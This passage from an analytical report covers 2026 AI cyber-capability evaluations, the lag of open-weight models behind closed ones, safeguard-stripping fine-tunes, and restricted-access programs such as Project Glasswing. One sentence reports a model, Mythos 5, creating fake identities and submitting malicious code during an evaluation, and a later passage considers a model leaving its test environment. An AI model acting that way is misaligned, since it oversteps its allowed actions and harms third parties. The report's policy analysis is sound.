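The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger in biology, where specialised models can be small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3. If similar tools turned out to help with weapons, a policy that covered only the largest developers could miss them.

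Governments can restrict or monitor the chips that rivals need, but falling costs weaken this control as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if a rule covers training runs above a certain size, regulators must keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the approach would probably stop working.

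### How fast costs fall

For people who already have access to a model, however they got it, the relevant cost is that of using it. A rival who starts from scratch must also pay for training. The best-known recent estimate covers only the cost of use.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

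The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily between those points, the $1,000 task would cost less than $30 after one year and less than $4 after two. One possible reason for the fast early drop is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too.

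None of the five tests measured hacking, so applying this rate to the $1,000 Firefox exploits would be a guess. A real attack may also need many attempts and a person to check the results. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) sees the 13-fold figure as a reason to worry less about open models. He argues that the leading models are getting cheaper as well as smarter, so they can compete with open models on price. That may be true for ordinary customers, but someone planning a crime might pay more for a model that nobody monitors.

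The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. If training a model takes $100 million worth of computing today, matching it in two years would cost $1 million at the central estimate, $25 million at the slow end of the range and $40,000 at the fast end, even if chips got no cheaper.

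The range is wide because companies often keep training costs secret and models soon get nearly everything right on older tests, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including data written by other models. Some improvements help large projects more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If this holds generally, a group with few chips will benefit less from new methods than the average suggests.

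Followers may improve faster than leaders because they know what is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated how quickly the computing needed to match earlier models fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, it fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the analysis averaged the results. The post's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because its results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The critic also thought that developers had tuned the later models more closely to the tests, which would exaggerate the progress.

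These figures are too uncertain to predict when a particular group could afford to train a dangerous model. But even if the computing needed only halved each year, it would fall by three-quarters in two years.

### Improvement after release

A capability can also spread when someone adapts a model that is already available, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or removing its safeguards. This usually costs far less than training a new model, because the original provider has already paid for the initial training.

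Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told one such model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have followed it.

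Image generators provide a clearer case of actual harm. People have modified open-weight diffusion models, a type that includes Stable Diffusion, to make sexual abuse images of children. Casper and colleagues report that these modified models have become the most common tools for producing such synthetic images, citing sources that include a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find this material online and have it removed. Stable Diffusion's weights had become public only two years before that report.

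One person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with many others, and the filters and bans on a hosted image generator do not apply to those copies. Taking an image off a website does not affect the model that made it.

Offenders needed only an image generator that was good enough, not the best one available. Providers can restrict newer and better generators, but copies of older ones will still work.

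## How long do openly available models take to catch up?

When a provider withholds a dangerous model, it delays the spread of that model's capabilities until someone else publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. AISI has measured this delay for hacking, and most of its results for 2026 fall between four and seven months.

### How to measure a lag

Testers score a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model scores 40% in June and the first closed model to score 40% came out in February, the lag is four months.

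Measuring the lag by when an open model matches a closed model's score assumes that equal scores mean equal danger. Two models can each solve 40% of the tasks without solving the same ones, and an attacker may need only one of those tasks. The comparison is also unfair if testers drew out more of one model's abilities than the other's. And because the lag is counted from the closed model's release, it leaves out any time the developer spent using the model privately before then.

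If a test is so easy that every model passes, or so hard that every model fails, the scores tie and can't be used to measure the lag.

### AISI's first estimate

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

One set of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suited someone technical with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that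 models read and write.)

The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and compared the average number of steps completed. In the table, Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.3-Codex is OpenAI's.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
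| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. V4-Pro's result on the range doesn't quite fit that estimate, because Sonnet 4.5 got further despite coming out seven months earlier and not being the best closed model of its time. But GLM-5.2 matters more to anyone worried about the most capable model available for download.

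AISI had earlier run similar internal tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025 and found a lag of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed since, though the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. The narrow tasks are the better evidence because GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty, and the same closed models remained its closest matches when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

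On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, someone might get it further by improving the software around it, without waiting for a new model.

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

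At these prices, one run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro, but 70 attempts help little if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same place each time.

### Kimi K3

AISI's July study left out Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. The results of its joint test with CAISI that month looked much more reassuring.

On the range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, well above GLM-5.2's 11 but far below the leading American models. By then, four closed models had finished the range. The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it in one.

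The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model must write an exploit for a real flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. It gets credit for partial progress, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

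UK AISI and CAISI also placed the models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a given task, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale is uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models were given a wider range of tests.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests because they were comparing what the models could do. With the safeguards on, an ordinary customer of the American companies would have got less help with an attack.

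### Why a large gap can go with a short lag

AISI's two July publications can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. One measures the lag, which is the time it takes to reach the same score, and by that measure open-weight models are only months behind. The other measures the gap, which is the difference between two scores on the same date, and by that measure the best open-weight model is far behind. On a graph with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lag is a horizontal distance and the gap a vertical one.

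If the best closed models improve by *r* points a month and open-weight models follow *L* months behind, the gap is *r* × *L* points. If closed models start improving twice as fast, the gap will eventually double even if the lag stays the same.

Something like this happened on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. By July the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 averaged 17, more than 11 steps behind them, but closed models had passed that level between February and April, so it lagged by roughly three to five months on this measure.

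The same calculation does not work for the last stage of ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 never reached it. In July, the lag for that ability was still growing, so its final length was unknown.

A defender with access to the best closed models may care more about the gap, because it affects whether their tools can find flaws that an attacker's tools miss. The lag matters more to a hospital that wants to know how much time it has to repair its systems before a particular kind of attack becomes available to everyone.

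AISI measures the lag when an open-weight model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. It then grows as closed models improve and the open-weight model stays the same. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model for hacking just before its successor's weights came out in November, open-weight models were then seven to nine months behind closed ones.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not show whether open-weight models would make the same jump as quickly. In December it published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released as a service in October and as open weights in November. AISI compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the leading closed models of June 2026, and concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

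*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three new ranges used in the test. Doing Life is a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI left exposed on purpose. The machines also have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no planted route.

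| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 full attacks, step 20 on average | 2 of 10 full attacks, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 full attacks | 0 of 10, step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. It used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and the model refused nothing.

There were too few attempts to show that the open-weight model was better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. The similar average number of steps is some further reason to think the models were close. The tie on Zero Energy adds little evidence, because two models that both fail may still differ greatly in ability. The evidence that the two models match therefore comes mostly from one network, tested in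 an easier and a harder version.

Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 in total on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failures may cost more, since a model that gets stuck can keep going until it uses up its budget of 200 million tokens. The $42 also reflects what Moonshot charges for its own service, not the cost of running the model privately. Even so, the cost would be unlikely to stop a criminal who expected a large ransom.

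#### When does the count start?

The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four and a half months if measured from the release of Mythos 5 to the start of Moonshot's service, or about five if measured to the publication of the weights. The publication date is better for judging when Moonshot lost control of the model, but attackers could have tried the service as soon as it opened.

The starting date is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview in hacking tests. If Mythos Preview could have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new ranges, the lag should be counted from April. It would then be about six and a half months to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service, or seven to the release of its weights. None of these choices would move the result far outside AISI's range of four to seven months.

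The first closed model to reach a given level may also depend on the test. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, though GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones slightly less often.

### How far the tests reflect real attacks

Like The Last Ones, the new ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two Doing Life networks also had a planted route to the end and no cloud services. A model that can complete them is a danger to small, badly defended networks, but not necessarily to well-defended ones.

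This affects the estimate of danger more than the estimate of the lag, because the closed and open-weight models had the same advantages. The lag estimate could still be wrong if one kind of model tends to set off more alarms. If a closed and an open-weight model both finished an attack, but the open-weight one set off ten times as many alarms, they would tie in AISI's test, but a company with a good security team might stop only the open-weight one.

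AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The lag for a skilled and patient attacker could therefore be shorter than the measured one.

The December tests also didn't cover writing exploits, the area where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind. This matters because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model could match Mythos 5 at moving through a network with known weaknesses and still be much worse at turning a newly found flaw into an attack.

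### The forecast for 2027

In its December study, AISI cited a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on defending their computers. The NCSC expects that the capabilities of today's best closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that have solved the Zero Energy range, was available by 23 October 2026. If open-weight models stay behind by the measured four to seven months, one of them should be able to solve the range by late May 2027. That would be more serious than the spread of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because AISI's security review of Zero Energy had found no known way in.

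But this only extends a short trend. AISI says it is uncertain whether the lag will change. Its studies cover a handful of open-weight models, and a company chose to release each one. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow even while their closed models kept improving.

The lag would also become harder to measure if the leading providers stopped releasing their strongest models. Outsiders would no longer know when an ability first appeared, so they could not tell how long an open-weight model took to match it. They might see no lag at all, because the open-weight model would be the first model with that ability they could test.

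### General ability

Open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones on general tests than in hacking. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro an overall score of 55 in October. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, so on this measure the lag was at most the time since Opus 5.5 came out.

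Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher overall score than GPT-6 Astra, but it failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had solved. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to which model is better at hacking.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, showed a similar pattern. The Decoder, a news site about AI, noted that Kimi K3 scored close to leading American models on popular tests but was far behind in hacking and mathematics. Distillation is a plausible reason, though nobody has shown that it is the right one. As The Decoder suggested when it covered the joint test, Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on the Doing Life ranges about three months after Kimi K3 came out, and Moonshot attributes the new model's general improvement to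 doing much more of its own training.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. All seven models in the comparison scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, so the test barely distinguished them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had the lowest MMLU-Pro score of the seven but the highest Cybench score of any open-weight model.

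Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the lag also varied widely by task, from about 5 to 22 months, as *Beyond the Binary* notes. Open-weight models have since improved quickly enough that the upper end looks out of date, at least for popular tests.

### Biology and loss of control

None of these studies measured a lag in biology, and the figures for hacking cannot be used to estimate one. AISI says that its July results support no inferences about other capabilities.

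General scores are not a safe substitute either. *Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company had flagged in 2025 as possibly helpful for making weapons, with an updated version of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. R1 did better on a set of combined tests, but in CAISI's evaluation the same version did worse than Opus 4 on both hacking tests, scoring 36.0% against 66.7% on one of them. The combined score could be misleading about biology too, in either direction, so R1's higher score doesn't establish that a comparable danger was already available to everyone.

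A lag in biology would also be harder to measure. AISI can run a simulated network attack ten times, with the model doing all the work. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes volunteers, equipment and weeks or months of work, and researchers would have to repeat the trial for each model they compared. By the time they finished, a newer open-weight model might be out. Written tests are quicker but can overstate the danger.

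The measurement also depends on an ability appearing in a closed model first and in an open-weight one later, which may not always happen. In biology, a small specialised model could provide a dangerous ability, and a university might publish its weights straight away. The lag would then be zero, even if open-weight chatbots were far behind closed ones.

The danger of losing control of a model depends partly on what the model tends to do when nobody is directing it. Of two models with the same hacking score, one might never leave its test environment while the other leaves whenever doing so helps it finish a task. An open-weight model that has reached last spring's level of ability could behave either way.

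## What have providers achieved by restricting access?

In 2026, AI companies and the US government held back several models and some of the flaws those models had found. Selected companies used the time to repair hundreds of flaws in widely used software, but open-source projects repaired only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restrictions and repairs prevented.

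### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April together with Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The project let organisations that maintain important software use the model to search that software for flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. Many of the partners had received the model several weeks before the announcement.

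A short list of members can protect many people, because a flaw in a browser or an operating system exposes everyone who runs it. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 came in November, slightly before that period began.

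After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6. That was not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The US government also tried Mythos on its own systems, and an official said it found flaws in classified ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

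Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' work. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can fix its own software without telling anyone which model found the flaw. The public record covers only open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

### The public ledger

Anthropic itself searches open-source projects for security flaws and lists its findings in a public ledger. Describing an unrepaired flaw there would help attackers, so Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. This check does not show that the flaw was real or serious.

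On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs, finding 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026).

| Count | VulnCheck's September review | 2 November | Change |
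|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

The dashboard shows 208 more patches over those two months, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the 15 additional fixes and calls the period's figures damning. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows of, including those from maintainers who never answered the report. The dashboard is the better guide to how much software has a patch available, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

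Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. But the backlog was growing. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. From then until November, the totals grew by about 21 reported flaws and about three patches a day.

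#### Wrong and exaggerated reports

Some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. Outside security firms reviewed only 17% of the candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

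Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that leaves projects to sort the findings themselves. The outside firms' success rate is therefore a poor guide to what curl can expect.

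Anthropic's models also tend to overstate how dangerous flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that where the ledger gave both ratings, the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws and has an interest in the debate, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

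In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) also objected, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but this means outsiders cannot fully verify the benefits during the months when the restriction is supposed to be helping.

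#### Why more time might not help much

By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies this manual review as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down. A few more months of exclusive access would probably have added more to the backlog than to the number of repairs, unless someone also paid for more reviewers.

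Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Users of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic sold to the public. Having staff who could change the code mattered more to these customers than admission to Glasswing.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated flaws to repair. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed one way of exploiting a flaw but left another open, or changed how the program behaved. Simpler repairs may go better, and newer models have come out since the test.

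### Leaks

A small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed where the model was using information that hackers had taken from another company. About two weeks later, the group still had access but had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

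The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that unauthorised access was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the companies allowed to use the model probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

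Adding members makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is 87%.

Anthropic has found little misuse of its strongest models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of distillation. The others involved weaker Claude models that were open to ordinary customers. One would expect this pattern if the restriction worked, but Anthropic selected the cases and could include only operations it had detected.

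Controls on customers also do not control what the model itself does. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, in a July evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Cryptography

A provider can withhold a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. Anthropic published two discoveries about cryptography in July, but in December both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld others.

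One of the July discoveries was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. It did not affect systems in use. The other was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found this attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

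Halving the strength of a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break reduces the attacker's work to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. Anthropic released code that should recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No system in use depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone.

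Finding the flaw in HAWK is probably the clearest success of the year, though Anthropic achieved it by using the model early, and restricting others' access may have added nothing. An honest outsider with the same model could have found and reported the flaw, but an attacker could have kept it secret until banks and governments adopted HAWK, then forged their signatures. The restriction made such an attack less likely, but nobody knows whether any attacker would have looked for the flaw.

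The December findings are harder to handle because they concern cryptography that people already use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. According to Constantin (2026), they will not publish their methods.

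A patch to one program cannot repair a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Everyone who relies on the method has to switch to newer standards that do not share the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to take several years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and a small computing staff will probably need longer.

The weaknesses may not stay secret that long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The companies also had to reveal part of the secret, because few organisations would replace working cryptography without a warning. Other researchers can infer from the warning that there is something to find.

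### The June shutdown

The US government imposed the most sweeping restriction of the year on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In early June, the government had set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with it before release.

Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic* by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes broad restrictions on open models. They returned on 1 July, when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026).

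The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, whom Anthropic's restrictions were supposed to help. It also took Fable 5 away from the public, although that version already passed cybersecurity questions to a different model. The day after the directive, Zhipu AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and made American models look unreliable.

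Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government acted in response to a vulnerability that Anthropic considered common among openly available models. They support some government review but worry about improvised bans, partly because bans could discourage companies from reporting dangers. If a company found a dangerous biological ability in its next model and expected a ban, its executives might decide not to tell anyone, and the government would lose time to prepare.

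Eighteen days could have been enough for defenders to repair a particular flaw if they had kept access to the model and known what to look for. Neither account mentions a repair that the shutdown made possible.

### Vetted access

Anthropic has since moved from a list of partners to an application process. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave approved security professionals looser safeguards. The new scheme has three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology.

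The newest public version, Fable 5.2, and the vetted one, Mythos 5.2, are again the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 74.6% on one test of scientific work and Mythos scored 75.3%, so on that test the safeguards would hinder an ordinary scientist little. They hinder legitimate work more when it looks like misuse, which is why the vetted schemes exist. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse by people it has approved.

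These schemes let defenders keep using a strong model after the first emergency, but they will have to grow very large. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With that many users, a provider would have to assume that some impostors get in, and rely on monitoring to catch them.

In biology, early access does less to protect people than in software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software companies may have needed only a few weeks to patch their code after Mythos Preview. Developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and setting up systems to detect new pathogens take far longer. A vetted biologist may use the model to design a better treatment, but others have to test, manufacture and distribute it. If a restriction lasts only until a rival catches up, a government that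 starts preparing when the model appears may not be ready in time.

### Did other models find the same flaws?

The R Street Institute argues that restricting one provider's model may determine only who can use a capability easily. Its main evidence is that two security firms, Aisle and Vidoc, ran many older open-weight models in parallel on the same software and within weeks got results comparable to Mythos Preview's. Aisle compared this approach to replacing one brilliant detective with a thousand adequate ones. The Japanese company Sakana AI made a similar claim for Fugu, a system that coordinates several models.

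The strength of this evidence depends on what the firms gave the models in advance, which the R Street Institute does not say. The firms at least had a head start in choosing where to look, because Anthropic had already named OpenBSD and FFmpeg as programs with serious old flaws and had published technical details of some flaws that the developers had patched. If the firms also gave the models the right section of code, the models did not have to do most of the searching.

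Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and one of them has a serious flaw. A small model flags a flawed function 90% of the time but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It looks excellent if a tester shows it only the flawed function. If it has to search the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms, which someone has to check to find the real flaw. A better system might test the functions it flags, for example by trying to crash the program, and discard many of the false alarms. A fair comparison with Mythos Preview would give both systems the whole program and no hints, and would count false alarms as well as flaws found.

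Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found.

#### From a flaw to an attack

Finding a flaw is an early step in an attack. The attacker must also reach the faulty code, write a working exploit, get it past the target's defences and do something useful inside the network. A defender can start repairing the flaw as soon as they know where it is. If open models can match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, defenders could have done much of Glasswing's searching with those models.

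Even if so, attackers may still have lost something when Anthropic withheld the model. Mythos Preview could chain several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine, and it was the first model to finish a whole simulated attack on The Last Ones. Three months later, the best open-weight model scored less than half as high as the leading American models at writing exploits. The R Street Institute's comparison covers finding flaws in code, so it does not test this part of the claim.

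A restriction that only makes a capability harder to use may still stop criminals who would not bother to coordinate dozens of models and sort through their false alarms. This obstacle shrinks as single models that anyone can download improve. The R Street Institute itself reports that after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to strip its safety controls.

Patches can also help attackers. The open-weight GLM 5.3 wrote its Firefox exploits by studying patches that had not yet reached users. When a Glasswing partner publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The months of restricted access help people who install the patch promptly, but those who delay may be in more danger than before.

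### The missing comparison

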